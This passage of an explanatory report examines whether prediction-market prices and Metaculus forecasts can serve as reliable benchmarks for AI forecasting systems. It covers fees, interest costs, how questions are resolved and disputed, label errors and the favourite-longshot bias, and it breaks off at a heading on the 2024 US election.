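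These models connect the price to what traders believe, and traders can be wrong. Outcome data are needed to check whether events priced at 60 cents happen about 60% of the time, and those data show some consistent biases. Polymarket tells readers that the price "directly represents the market's belief in the probability". Kalshi's *Price Graph* more cautiously states that its graphs "don't offer absolute probabilities".

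### Fees

Both exchanges charge takers a fee proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at 50 cents and shrinks towards 0 and $1:

fee = number of shares × rate × p × (1 − p).

The data provider Allium gives Kalshi's standard rate for takers as 0.07, and Kalshi listed the same rate in a 2022 filing with its regulator, along with no settlement fee. Makers pay nothing under the standard schedule, but Kalshi can set a maker fee for a particular series of contracts, based on a rate of 0.0175. Polymarket charged nothing for years, then introduced taker fees in stages during 2026. Its current rates follow a change scheduled for 20 November 2026, which raised the rate on elections from 0.04 to 0.05 and cut the rate on economics from 0.05 to 0.01.

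| Market | Taker rate | Fee on 100 shares at 50 cents | Fee on 100 shares at 95 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, standard | 0.07 | $1.75 | $0.33 |
| Polymarket, elections, sport, finance and technology | 0.05 | $1.25 | $0.24 |
| Polymarket, economics and most other politics | 0.01 | $0.25 | $0.05 |
| Polymarket, geopolitics | 0 | $0 | $0 |

Fees and the spread together create a range of probabilities in which a trader can't expect to profit by accepting an existing offer. In the deep book above, after Kalshi's fee, buying a Yes share at 74 cents costs 75.3 cents, and selling one at 71 cents brings in 69.6 cents. A trader who thinks the chance is between 69.6% and 75.3% therefore has no reason to accept either offer, though they can still post their own and wait. A system that forecasts 75% when the midpoint is 72.5% may be right, but its disagreement with the market is too small for a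 trader to profit by accepting an existing offer.

According to the trade publication InGame (2026), the broker Robinhood charges a flat 2 cents per contract, which doubles the cost of a 2-cent long shot.

### Money tied up until settlement

A market price can stay below the probability that all traders agree on, because they can't invest the money they spend on shares elsewhere until they sell or the question resolves. Suppose everyone agrees that an event has a 99% chance of happening, a Yes share pays $1 in a year if it happens, and safe investments earn 4% a year. The share is then worth 0.99/1.04, or about 95 cents, today.

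The same calculation can inflate the price of unlikely events. Suppose everyone agrees that an event has a 1% chance of happening within a year. The obvious correction to a price of 4 cents is to buy No at 96 cents, which has an expected payout of 99 cents. That is a return of about 3%, less than the safe investment pays. In general, if the true chance is q and the interest rate is r, a one-year price can sit anywhere between

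q/(1 + r) and (q + r)/(1 + r)

without giving anyone who knows q a reason to trade. For a 1% chance and 4% interest, the range is roughly 1 to 5 cents. Over five years, with interest compounding, the upper end rises to more than 18 cents. A few enthusiasts could hold the price there, and better-informed traders would have no financial reason to bet against them.

Interest on positions removes most of this distortion. Kalshi pays 3.5% a year on both cash and open positions, so if safe investments earn 4%, waiting costs a trader only about 0.5% a year. The 99% contract is then worth about 98.5 cents, and the five-year price of the 1% event can't rise much above 3 cents. Kalshi can change the rate at any time, and it pays interest only to eligible users in the United States with an average monthly balance of at least $250, so smaller accounts still bear the full cost.

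The distortion matters most for the long-dated questions that interest many evaluators. If it makes prices on five-year long shots too high, a system can score better than the market by lowering every such price, without knowing anything about the events. An evaluator can test for this by also scoring the market price after a simple interest-rate correction.

### Outcome sets that do not add up to 100%

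Exchanges usually list an election as a separate Yes-or-No contract for each candidate. If exactly one candidate will win, the candidates' probabilities must total 100%, but the prices of the Yes contracts can add up to more or less than that.

| Candidate | Best bid | Best ask | Midpoint | Midpoint rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44 | 48 | 46 | 44.2 |
| B | 29 | 33 | 31 | 29.8 |
| C | 16 | 20 | 18 | 17.3 |
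| D | 7 | 11 | 9 | 8.7 |
| Total | 96 | 112 | 104 | 100 |

Buying a Yes share in every candidate costs $1.12 and pays $1. Selling one of each brings in 96 cents and costs $1 when somebody wins. Neither trade makes money, so traders have no sure profit to gain by pushing the total of the midpoints back to 100 cents. They have one only if the asks total less than 100 cents or the bids total more, and fees and the cost of tying up money until the market settles widen the range of totals at which no sure profit exists. In a field of 20 candidates, one extra cent on each adds 20 cents to the total.

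The usual fix is to divide each price by the total, as in the last column. This lowers every price by the same proportion, so the favourite's price falls the most. If the excess comes from overpriced long shots, this moves the favourite's probability in the wrong direction. A benchmark that uses only one candidate's contract as a question avoids the rescaling but keeps the excess. As with Metaculus's question groups, a benchmark's documentation should state whether prices were rescaled.

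### Where the money is

According to the Pew Research Center (2026), Kalshi and Polymarket together handled about $24 billion of trading in April 2026, up from under $5 billion seven months earlier, not counting Polymarket's separate US exchange. The betting-analytics firm Blask reports $31 billion for Kalshi in June 2026, $10.8 billion for Polymarket's international exchange and $3.5 billion for its US one. These June totals are probably unusually high because of the World Cup.

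Sport made up about 85% of Kalshi's June volume, which left roughly $4.7 billion for all other subjects, including politics, economics, cryptocurrency, weather and science. According to the trading firm River Markets, sport accounted for about 38% of the $36.2 billion traded on Polymarket in the year to February 2026, compared with 87% of Kalshi's $39.7 billion. Polymarket is therefore the more promising source of prices on politics and world affairs, although cryptocurrency also makes up a large share of its volume.

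These totals also overstate how much people have staked. Notional volume, the measure behind Kalshi's June figure, counts each contract at its $1 face value, so 10,000 contracts bought at 2 cents count as $10,000, although the buyer paid $200. Volume can also include wash trades, in which people trade with themselves.

The number of markets is even less informative than the volume. Kalshi has listed more than seven million, but Bartlett and O'Hara count 87% of them as parlays, which combine several bets into one. Roughly a million standalone markets remain. (The 87% is a share of listings, not of money, and it is a coincidence that it matches the share of volume in sport.)

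Most of the standalone markets that Bartlett and O'Hara examined were small. Some were about a single company or person, such as whether a chief executive will leave, and others were about broad indicators, such as inflation or the S&P 500. Kalshi had kept no usable quotes for nearly three-quarters of the company-and-person markets, and the median market without quotes traded 843 contracts in its lifetime. For broad indicators, the median without quotes was 310. A $1,000 order at 50 cents per contract would buy 2,000 contracts, more than twice the lifetime trading of the median company-and-person market without quotes.

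Political traders also seem to trade less often. Pew Research Center's *Sports traders tend to be more active* (2026) followed 11,989 Polymarket accounts for six weeks in May and June 2026. Accounts that traded mainly on sport made a median of 69 trades, compared with 13 for those that traded mainly on politics. Infrequent trading makes the last trade price a riskier measure of probability on small political questions, where hours or days may pass between trades. It doesn't prove that political prices react slowly, because a large market can have many occasional traders.

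Prices on long-dated scientific questions are likely to be the least reliable as probabilities, since these questions attract few casual bettors and tie up money for years. An evaluator comparing a system's forecasts with market prices should select markets by their spread and their depth near the midpoint when the forecast is made. A reasonable test is to calculate how far a $1,000 order in each direction would move the midpoint, and to drop the question if that movement is larger than the differences between forecasters that the benchmark is meant to detect.

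## How are questions worded and settled?

A forecast answers a written question, and someone has to decide what the correct answer was. Evaluators who take questions from Metaculus, Polymarket or Kalshi therefore depend on the platform's choice of subjects, its wording of the questions and its rulings on the outcomes.

Metaculus staff write many of the site's questions. Any logged-in user can propose others, and moderators pick the best and edit them. Metaculus prioritizes science, technology, AI, health, geopolitics and effective altruism, and tries to publish only as many questions as its forecasters can properly consider. In its advice to writers, it rejects "When will the United States collapse?" as too vague and suggests asking what the country's score will be in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. The replacement is much easier to settle, but it covers something narrower than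 collapse.

Kalshi and Polymarket charge fees on trades, so they have a commercial reason to list whatever people want to bet on. Users can suggest markets to Kalshi, but Kalshi writes the contract terms. A benchmark built from the busiest exchange markets will mostly test forecasts of games and prices unless its developers filter by subject. A benchmark built from Metaculus covers what Metaculus staff and volunteers find important, which suits most evaluators better but still reflects those people's choices.

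Metaculus accepts numbers and dates as answers, while an exchange contract normally pays $1 or nothing. For a numerical question, an exchange lists several contracts with different thresholds. If "inflation above 3%" trades at 70 cents and "inflation above 4%" at 25 cents, the prices imply a 45% chance of inflation between 3% and 4%. These contracts all depend on one inflation report, so an evaluator shouldn't count them as separate tests.

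Numeric questions on Metaculus can also lose information when their range has an open end, because a result beyond the limit resolves only as above or below it. For example, a question about core US inflation in 2021 resolved as more than 6.5%, so the resolution doesn't show the exact figure.

Time horizons range from an hour or less for some Polymarket bitcoin price contracts to decades for some Metaculus questions. Questions with long horizons are harder to write because the author has to anticipate more ways the world could change.

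### The fine print

On Polymarket, the title describes a question, but the rules below it determine the outcome. The rules specify a source, an end date and how edge cases are handled. Kalshi's terms can be very detailed. In one of its golf contracts, a player who misses a second cut still counts as having made the cut. If a player withdraws before teeing off, the contract pays a "last fair price" that Kalshi sets at its sole discretion.

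Metaculus fills some gaps with default rules. Deadlines are in Coordinated Universal Time unless the question specifies another zone. If a named source disappears, staff look for an equivalent. The resolution criteria override the background text where the two conflict. Staff also use common sense. For example, a question on whether a nuclear detonation will occur in a Japanese city by 2030 obviously excludes 1945. But staff couldn't use common sense to settle a question on whether Facebook would introduce a feature explaining its news feed recommendations. It resolved as ambiguous because Facebook had already introduced one before the question opened, which the question's author hadn't known.

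A benchmark that gives a model only a question's title partly tests whether the model can guess the resolution rules. Traders can read those rules, so comparing the model's forecast with the market price is unfair unless the model gets them too.

The rules can also change while a question is open. Metaculus sometimes clarifies a question, usually soon after it opens, when forecasters can still update with little harm to their scores. If a late clarification would change the question's meaning, staff may annul the question instead. Polymarket publishes clarifications under the heading "Additional context" and says they can't change a question's fundamental intent, but traders have accused the company of issuing some that did.

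Kalshi can amend the terms of contracts that people are already trading. In October 2025, it changed how it would determine the outcomes of certain election contracts through a filing with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), *CFTC Emergency Rule Filing Regarding the Determination of Election Contracts* (2025). Evaluators should save the full rules and the price at the time of each forecast. Otherwise a later reader may judge the forecast by wording that the forecaster never saw.

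### How each platform reaches a ruling

Only administrators can resolve public questions on Metaculus. A yes-or-no question can resolve as Yes, No, Ambiguous or Annulled. "Ambiguous" means nobody can establish what happened, for example because reports conflict. "Annulled" means the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them, perhaps because it rested on an assumption that turned out to be false. Metaculus introduced this distinction in April 2023 and does not score either kind of question.

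Some questions, such as whether a government has secretly done something, have a clear way to resolve Yes but not No. If the only alternative to Yes is annulment, forecasters lose nothing by entering 99%, whatever they believe. Metaculus lists this imbalance among its reasons for annulling questions.

Metaculus forecasters who disagree with a resolution can tag the administrators in a comment. Metaculus sometimes corrects a resolution, but it demands stronger evidence from people who first complain about the wording after a question has closed. For questions it thinks could be among the top 1% in impact, it can name a Resolution Council, a person or group who decides how the question resolves.

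Polymarket's international exchange leaves most rulings to UMA, a cryptocurrency project that runs an "oracle", a service that reports real-world facts to programs on a blockchain. Someone proposes an outcome and deposits a bond, typically $750. Anyone can dispute the proposal within two hours by depositing the same amount. If nobody does, the outcome stands and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. A first dispute leads to a new proposal, and a second dispute sends the question to the holders of UMA's token, who debate for a day or two and then vote for about two days. A question that reaches a vote takes four to six days in total.

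*How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* (Shepstone, 2026), published by the trade site DeFi Rate, explains the incentives for UMA voters. Voters commit to their votes in secret before revealing them, and those who vote against the majority can lose some of the tokens they have staked. The designers assume that voters will report the truth because they expect others to do the same. This should work well for football results, but when a question's wording is unclear, the safest vote is whatever most other voters will probably choose, which could be Polymarket's own clarification. Shepstone cites an analysis that found no case of UMA overturning such a clarification.

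Votes are weighted by tokens. Nine token holders control half the voting power, according to *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026). Voters don't have to reveal whether they have money on the outcome.

In September 2025 Polymarket began to restrict who can propose outcomes. Its documentation still says anyone can propose one, but Polymarket Guide's *Whitelist* explains that most markets accept proposals only from approved addresses. Under UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025), an address qualified if it had made at least five proposals in the previous six months and had 95% accuracy. By November, 177 addresses had qualified. Anyone can still dispute a proposal.

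UMA reports that wrong proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% between August and the first month under the new rule. This compares only two months, but a fall this large suggests that many earlier disputes came from careless or premature proposals. A dispute rate from before September 2025 is therefore a poor measure of how many questions had unclear wording. OpenZeppelin, a security firm that audited more recent software, says it also allows different bonds and challenge periods for different markets, so the $750 bond and two-hour challenge period may not apply everywhere.

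Some Polymarket questions bypass this process. Contracts on whether a cryptocurrency will go up or down settle automatically by comparing average prices from a price feed at the start and end of the period. If the two are equal, the contract resolves as Up. On Polymarket's separate US exchange, the company's staff decide outcomes.

Kalshi files the terms of each contract with the CFTC and certifies that they comply with the law. The terms name the sources Kalshi will use to determine the outcome, such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics for economic data or a league and the Associated Press for sport. After the contract expires, Kalshi applies the terms to the source's data. This can take from one hour to more than twelve, according to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*.

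Kalshi's markets team makes the ruling, and a committee of Kalshi's board can decide unclear cases. Kalshi's rules also let it settle a contract at the last traded price if it can't determine the outcome. Traders can ask Kalshi to settle a market but have no equivalent of UMA's dispute process. Kalshi's January 2025 rulebook sends claims against the exchange to binding arbitration, so Shepstone isn't quite right that traders have no formal arbitration. But Kalshi is liable only if the arbitrators find gross negligence, recklessness or fraud, which few traders with an ordinary complaint about wording could prove.

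### Disputed rulings

In March 2025 Polymarket ran a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the Trump administration before April. The market resolved Yes without a confirmed deal, after more than $7 million had been traded. According to Shepstone, one large holder cast five million UMA tokens from three accounts, about a quarter of the vote. Polymarket called the case "unprecedented" but gave no refunds. By Shepstone's account, a benchmark that copied this resolution contains a wrong label.

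In a market on whether President Zelensky would wear a suit, traders had seen pictures of his outfit but disagreed about whether it counted as one. The market first moved to Yes, and UMA's token holders reversed that to No in July 2025. Neither answer is clearly wrong, because people don't agree on exactly what counts as a suit.

A much larger dispute followed in June 2026 over a Polymarket contract that would pay out if the United States and Iran reached a "permanent peace deal" by 15 June. The agreement had to state that hostilities had ended or would permanently cease, or otherwise clearly signal a lasting end to them, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). On 15 June the two governments announced a memorandum of understanding that included a 60-day ceasefire and left Iran's nuclear programme and sanctions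 for later talks.

Supporters of a Yes ruling pointed to both governments' statements that they had finalized a deal. Opponents replied that a 60-day ceasefire isn't permanent. On 17 June President Trump told reporters that if he didn't like the memorandum, "we'll go back to shooting at them". By that morning, more than 99% of the voting power used had backed Yes.

Trading on all the related peace-deal markets had reached $345 million. Polymarket kept them open during the dispute, so people could bet on the vote. 杨's *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议*, a Chinese account that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, put volume on the 15 June contract at up to $66 million early in the dispute. The Block reported more than $120 million by 17 June. A large part of the contract's volume therefore came after the announcement, when many traders were presumably betting on how token holders would read the word "permanent".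 An evaluator who recorded a price in those two days would have been recording a forecast of the vote rather than of diplomacy.

The timing of evidence caused another dispute that month, in a market on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin before 31 May. Traders argued that it had, but the company didn't disclose the sale until after the deadline, and the market resolved No.

Kalshi's main dispute of 2026 was about an exception for death in the terms of a market on whether Ali Khamenei would leave office as Iran's supreme leader before 1 March. US and Israeli airstrikes killed him on 28 February. Many holders of Yes shares expected $1 per share, but Kalshi applied the exception and settled at the last price before he died.

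Fox Business' *Prediction market Kalshi sued over $54M Iranian leader bets after 'death carveout'* reports that traders filed a $54 million class action. Circlo gives $54 million as the market's total volume, values the two main plaintiffs' positions at about $260, and reports that Kalshi reimbursed users for fees and net losses. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* puts the contract's volume at $21.7 million. Circlo's figure may be higher because it covers several deadlines. On 2 March, Kalshi filed an amendment adding the exception for deaths to its general rulebook.

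This clause changed what the price meant even before anyone died. Suppose traders thought there was a 10% chance that Khamenei would leave office alive, a 20% chance that he would die in office and a 70% chance that he would stay. A Yes share pays $1 in the first case and nothing in the third. If he dies without warning, it pays roughly its existing price, p. The fair price is then

p = 0.10 + 0.20p, which gives p = 0.125.

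Traders would put the chance of his being out of office by the deadline at 30%, but a share would cost 12.5 cents because the price is the probability that he leaves office given that he survives. A model that read only the title and forecast 30% would seem to disagree sharply with the market, even though its probability estimates were the same as the traders'.

### One halftime show, two rulings

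Kalshi and Polymarket both listed contracts on who would perform in the Super Bowl halftime show in February 2026. During Bad Bunny's set, the rapper Cardi B danced on stage and seemed to be singing, though she may only have mouthed the words.

According to Front Office Sports' *Cardi B Is Cautionary Tale for Prediction Markets* (2026), Kalshi's rules counted singing and dancing as a performance, but not just dancing in the background. Kalshi decided that it was unclear whether Cardi B had performed and settled the market at the last traded price, paying 26 cents per Yes share and 74 cents per No share. Its market on all possible performers had drawn more than $47 million.

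Polymarket required that Cardi B perform "live and in person". It later added that taking part without singing would qualify, and some traders complained that this clarification appeared only after the show. Someone disputed the first ruling of Yes, but Shepstone reports that the contract finally paid $1 to Yes holders. More than $5 million had been traded on Cardi B alone.

One Kalshi trader complained to the CFTC and asked for about $3,700. The law firm Steptoe reports that the commission distanced itself from the dispute and stressed that exchanges operate under their own rulebooks.

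Suppose a system gave a 90% chance that Cardi B would perform. Its Brier score is 0.01 under Polymarket's ruling. An evaluator using Kalshi's data could store the settlement value of 0.26 as the outcome, for a score of (0.90 − 0.26)² = 0.41, or round it down to No, for a score of 0.81. Neither treatment makes sense. Kalshi never ruled that she hadn't performed, and storing 0.26 scores the system against a market price instead of an outcome. The safest choice is to treat any fractional settlement as having no outcome.

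Pairs like this make it risky to match contracts across exchanges by title. If one contract trades at 60 cents and a seemingly identical one trades at 70, traders may agree about the event, and the price gap may come only from differences in the contracts' rules. If a system scores better on Polymarket's version of a question than on Kalshi's, the difference may come from how each exchange ruled on the outcome.

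### How often do questions fail?

The best figures come from *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used language models with web access to write 1,499 questions from news articles and company forecasts, then had other models resolve them about three months later. An expert forecaster checked a random sample of 100.

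The expert concluded that three of the 100 questions should have been annulled because the necessary data were unavailable. In one case a US government shutdown had stopped their collection, and in the other two the named source didn't publish them. The automatic system made four errors. It missed two of the three annulments and settled two other questions incorrectly, one as Yes and one as No.

From these counts, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of their questions need annulment and that the resolver is wrong 4.9% of the time. These estimates are slightly above the observed 3% and 4% because they use a uniform prior, which is equivalent to adding one failure and one success to the sample, giving (3 + 1)/102 and (4 + 1)/102. The 95% intervals are wide, from 1.1% to 8.4% for annulment and from 1.6% to 9.8% for errors.

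The paper compares its 3.9% with a historical annulment rate of about 8% on Metaculus and concludes that its questions match or exceed human-curated quality. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the interval for the generated questions includes 8%. The generated questions were also all due to resolve within about three months, whereas many Metaculus questions run for years, which leaves more time for problems to arise. Separately, outside experts judged 12 of 149 generated questions (8.1%) to be ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

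Annulment rates also depend on what counts as a question. Metaculus has conditional pairs, in which forecasters estimate how likely an event is if another event happens and if it doesn't. Once the condition is settled, Metaculus annuls the half that no longer applies. Counting these annulments will overstate how often questions are badly written.

Shepstone reports that about 98.5% of Polymarket markets resolve without a token-holder vote. The 1.5% that go to a vote can't be treated as an error rate, because voters may rule correctly and an undisputed ruling may be wrong. The figures also include a huge number of contracts on games and prices, which leave little room for argument. Political questions, which evaluators are more likely to use, probably go to a vote more often.

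Clerical errors happen too. In January 2026 Kalshi misgraded several markets on how many games American football teams would win. People who had correctly bet that the San Francisco 49ers would win more than 10.5 games got only their stakes back, although the team had won 12. Kalshi paid them in full after the case attracted wide attention online. A benchmark built from outcomes downloaded before the correction would still contain the error, so developers should check resolutions again some weeks later.

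### What wrong labels do to a score

In the sample that Bosse and colleagues checked, two outcomes in 100 were reversed. Even a 2% error rate can have a large effect on scores when forecasts are confident.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, each with a true 95% chance of Yes. Forecaster A says 95% every time, and forecaster B says 85%. With correct labels, A's expected Brier score is

0.95 × 0.0025 + 0.05 × 0.9025 = 0.0475.

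Now suppose that 20 randomly chosen questions have the wrong label. On those questions, A's small and large penalties change places, which raises the expected score to 0.8575. Over the whole benchmark, A expects

0.98 × 0.0475 + 0.02 × 0.8575 = 0.0637.

The same calculation for B gives the second row.

| | Correct labels | 2% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| A, who says 95% | 0.0475 | 0.0637 |
| B, who says 85% | 0.0575 | 0.0701 |
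| A's advantage | 0.0100 | 0.0064 |

The 20 errors make A's score about a third worse and remove 36% of A's advantage over B. Subtracting one forecaster's score from another's cancels the unavoidable part of the Brier score but not this effect, because a wrong label worsens the more confident forecaster's score more. The same applies if B is a market price and A is a system whose forecasts are in fact more accurate.

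Wrong labels can also reverse a ranking. If the true chance of Yes is 99% and 2% of labels are wrong, only about 97% of the labels will be Yes. A forecaster who says 96% will then have a better expected score than one who correctly says 99%, and this is also true of the log score. Benchmarks with many near-certain questions are the most vulnerable. Their developers can check for such errors by looking up the sources for every question on which a confident forecast apparently failed. They should also check a random sample of the other questions, because correcting only the errors that hurt confident forecasters would bias the scores in those forecasters' favour.

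Real errors are unlikely to be random. Bosse and colleagues found that their main resolver, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the rules allowed the source. It also did poorly on events that got little news coverage. For example, it wrongly resolved a question about whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list, because it took a lack of search results as evidence that nothing had happened. If such errors usually turn a true Yes into a No, they reward forecasters who lean towards No.

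A model that resolves questions may also make the same mistakes as a model that forecasts them. In the same study, Gemini 3 Pro had the best forecasting score, 0.134, against 0.149 for OpenAI's GPT-5. Shared mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole difference. With 2% of the labels reversed, that would require Gemini to have given the wrong answer a probability of about 90% on every one of those questions, while GPT-5 gave it about 10%. But a smaller bias would be hard to spot, so it is better to have a different model, or a person, settle the questions. Bosse and colleagues found that careful checking took a person an average of 13 minutes per question even with AI help, so checking all 1,499 would take about 325 hours.

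### Dropping disputed questions

A benchmark that leaves out every disputed or annulled question makes the world look more predictable than it was, because those questions aren't a random sample. Disputes often arise when something close to the event happens, such as an interim agreement in place of a peace treaty. Annulments often follow developments that the question's author didn't expect.

Suppose 100 questions ask whether various governments will reach an agreement by a deadline. Eighty end with a clear agreement and ten with none. The other ten end with a partial agreement, which the platform rules insufficient after a dispute. One forecaster gives a probability of 90% on every question, and another gives 80% on every question.

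| | All 100 questions | Without the ten disputed ones |
|---|---|---|
| Share resolving Yes | 80% | 89% |
| Brier score of the 90% forecaster | 0.170 | 0.099 |
| Brier score of the 80% forecaster | 0.160 | 0.107 |

The 80% forecaster correctly allowed for agreements that don't satisfy the rules, and scores better on the full set. The overconfident forecaster scores better once the disputed questions are removed.

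It makes sense to keep a disputed question if the platform's ruling is a reasonable reading of rules that every forecaster could see, but not if the ruling contradicts those rules, as the minerals ruling appears to, or if a later clarification changed their meaning. Developers should write down their policy on disputed questions before they see any scores, and publish results with and without the questions it excludes. If excluding those questions reverses the order of two systems, the benchmark can't show which is better.

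## How accurate are market prices and crowd forecasts?

Researchers make several decisions that affect measured accuracy, including whether to leave out disputed questions. When they record the price often matters more. Suppose a market on whether a bill will pass trades at 60 cents for 90 days, at 95 cents for the next nine and at 99 cents on its last day, and the bill passes. The market's Brier score is 0.0001 at the close, 0.16 a month earlier and 0.144 averaged over all 100 days.

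Closing prices mostly reflect news that traders have already read. Bürgi and colleagues found that the average gap between price and outcome on Kalshi shrank steadily over a contract's last ten days, then dropped steeply on the final day. An evaluator who tests a system weeks before the event needs to know how accurate the market was at that point, because closing prices would make the market look much harder to beat than it was.

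Researchers often take the market price at a fixed time before resolution, such as a week, but this can distort the results. Suppose traders bet on whether an event will happen within ten weeks, and the chance is 5% each week. A fair price starts at 40% and falls to 5% with one week left. If the event never happens, the price a week before resolution is 5%. If it happens in the third week, the market resolves early, and the price a week before that is 34%. Across many such markets, every one priced above 5% a week before resolution would resolve Yes. Those prices would look far too low, even though they were all fair. Taking prices at a fixed time after the question opened avoids this problem.

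A market's average Brier score also depends on its mix of questions. Near-certain questions improve the average even if the forecasting is no better, and about two-thirds of the Kalshi prices that Bürgi and colleagues collected were at most 10 cents or at least 90 cents.

Some studies use "calibration" in a different sense. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (Mancino, Sevim and colleagues, 2026) examined 679 of Polymarket's largest markets and concluded that 68% of the money traded went to "well-calibrated" ones, meaning those whose price a week before resolution was within 25 points of the outcome. A market priced at 70% fails this test whatever happens, and so will one in five markets correctly priced at 80%. The 68% is therefore the share of money that went to markets that were nearly settled a week ahead and then resolved as expected.

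Their data are still useful for showing the effect of time. Across all 679 markets, the average absolute difference between price and outcome was about 0.16 a week before resolution and 0.09 a day before. But this measure is unsuitable for ranking forecasters, because it isn't a proper score and rewards people for claiming certainty.

### The favourite-longshot bias

Bettors tend to pay too much for unlikely outcomes and too little for likely ones, a pattern economists call the favourite-longshot bias. Suppose contracts that cost 5 cents win 3% of the time. A trader who buys 100 of them pays $5 and collects $3 on average, a loss of 40%. Kalshi's standard fee adds about 33 cents to the cost and raises the loss to about 44%. A trader on the other side pays 95 cents for No contracts that win 97% of the time, and gains about 2% before fees.

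The loss is large, but the price is only two percentage points from the true probability. Forecasting 5% instead of 3% adds (0.05 − 0.03)² = 0.0004 to the expected Brier score.

Bürgi and colleagues found this bias on Kalshi in a sample of 46,282 contracts on 12,403 events, from the exchange's opening in 2021 to April 2025. Contracts that cost 10 cents or less lost more than 60% on average, while those above 50 cents made small gains. The average return before fees was −20%, with every contract counted equally. Weighted by money staked, the return before fees must be zero, because traders only pay each other.

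Part of the 60% loss probably comes from Kalshi's minimum price of one cent. A contract on an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance can't trade below that, and anyone who buys it at one cent can expect to lose 90% of their money.

The researchers also fitted a straight line to the prices and outcomes of the Yes contracts. With everything in cents, it is

average profit before fees = 0.034 × price − 1.74.

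On this fitted line, 5-cent contracts win about 3.4% of the time and 95-cent contracts about 96.5%. The gap between price and fitted win rate is below two percentage points at every price.

Takers lost 31.5% on average after fees, and makers lost 9.6%. Takers get worse prices, pay the fees and buy more of the cheapest contracts. Bürgi and colleagues reproduced these losses with a model in which traders disagree and slightly overestimate small chances. In the version they present, the average trader thinks an event with a 10% chance has a 13.6% chance.

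Returns after fees exaggerate the favorite-longshot bias. Kalshi's fee is 6.7% of the price of a 5-cent contract but 0.35% of the price of a 95-cent one, so long shots would have lower returns even if every price were exactly right. Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* analyses this effect. Evaluators should therefore look at how often contracts win rather than at what traders earned.

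The bias may be shrinking. The slope of the fitted line was 0.048 in 2024 and 0.021 in 2025, though the 2025 data cover only four months. Whelan predicts in *Presentation on Prediction Markets and their Future* that the bias will keep declining.

On Polymarket, whether buyers of long-shot contracts lose or gain money on average depends on how researchers group and weight the contracts. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analysed 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026. Buyers lost 19.3% of the money they spent on contracts priced below 10 cents, although the 95% interval includes zero. When each contract counted equally, the loss was 6.3%. When contracts on the same event were pooled and each event counted equally, buyers gained 4.1%.

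The result changes sign because long shots did worse in events with many contracts. Suppose they return −10% in these large events and +10% in small ones. If the large events hold three-quarters of the contracts but make up a quarter of the events, the average return is −5% by contract and +5% by event. A benchmark that takes one question from each event may therefore contain less of the bias than one that includes every candidate in every race. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that the bias also varied by subject. It appeared in politics and cryptocurrency, whereas long shots in sport made money.

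### Topic and time left

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured how calibration varies with the topic, the time left and the size of the trade, using 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. For each combination, Le estimated the power b that best converts the odds implied by prices into the odds at which events happened:

actual odds = (odds implied by the price)^b.

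Market prices can be corrected by raising the odds they imply to a power, b. (The full formula also has a constant for a general lean towards Yes or No.) If b is 1, prices are calibrated. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, and if it is below 1, they are too extreme. For political contracts on Kalshi between two days and a week before closing, b is 1.83. A price of 70 cents implies odds of 7 to 3, which the correction turns into about 4.7 to 1, a probability of about 83%.

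The table shows the probability that a price of 70 cents stands for on Kalshi, calculated from Le's values of b alone.

| Topic | Last hour | Two days to a week left | More than a month left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 76% | 83% | 81% |
| Sport | 72% | 71% | 81% |
| Cryptocurrency | 70% | 72% | 76% |
| Finance | 69% | 71% | 73% |
| Weather | 64% | 73% | 76% |

With more than a month left, prices in all five topics are too close to 50%, as one would expect if traders dislike tying up their money. Politics stands out because the bias is large even in the last week. Polymarket also shows this bias in politics, where the average b is 1.45, compared with 1.06 in both sport and cryptocurrency.

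Le counts time back from a contract's close, so contracts that closed early because the event had happened could explain some of this. They are unlikely to be the main cause, because Electoral College contracts depend on an election with a fixed date and still had values of b between 1.53 and 2.87.

A bigger worry is that many political contracts depend on the same few elections. If favourites happened to win most of the races in one year, prices would look too cautious even if they had been accurate. Le's Kalshi data contain only about 850 political events, and Le estimates that roughly half of the variation in b across topics, times and trade sizes is noise. The direction of the political bias is fairly well established, but the 83% is a rough figure.

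Political contracts also show why a good Brier score doesn't prove good calibration. On Kalshi, they had the best average score of Le's six topics (0.119, compared with 0.185 for sport) but by far the worst calibration. Their prices separated likely events from unlikely ones very well, even though the probabilities were miscalibrated. Correcting them would have improved the score by about 0.024.

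Bürgi and colleagues, by contrast, found one of their weakest biases in politics. They counted each contract equally and looked only at the last ten days before closing, whereas Le's overall estimates give more weight to larger trades. On Kalshi, b was 1.74 for political trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract. A benchmark that records one price per question is closer to Bürgi and colleagues' method, so its political prices may be less biased than the table suggests.

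Heavy trading doesn't reliably fix these errors. Bürgi and colleagues divided contracts into five groups by volume and found the bias in all of them, with only the lowest-volume group clearly worse. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) compared 1,019 markets and found no relationship between the number of trades and the Brier score. Markets with wider spreads had better scores. The paper suggests that well-informed specialists may dominate small markets. A simpler explanation is that long shots tend to have wide spreads and usually lose, which gives them good (low) Brier scores. These results don't show that very thin markets are safe to use, because Bürgi and colleagues excluded contracts with less than $1,000 of trading or a final spread above 20 cents.

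### The 2024 US election

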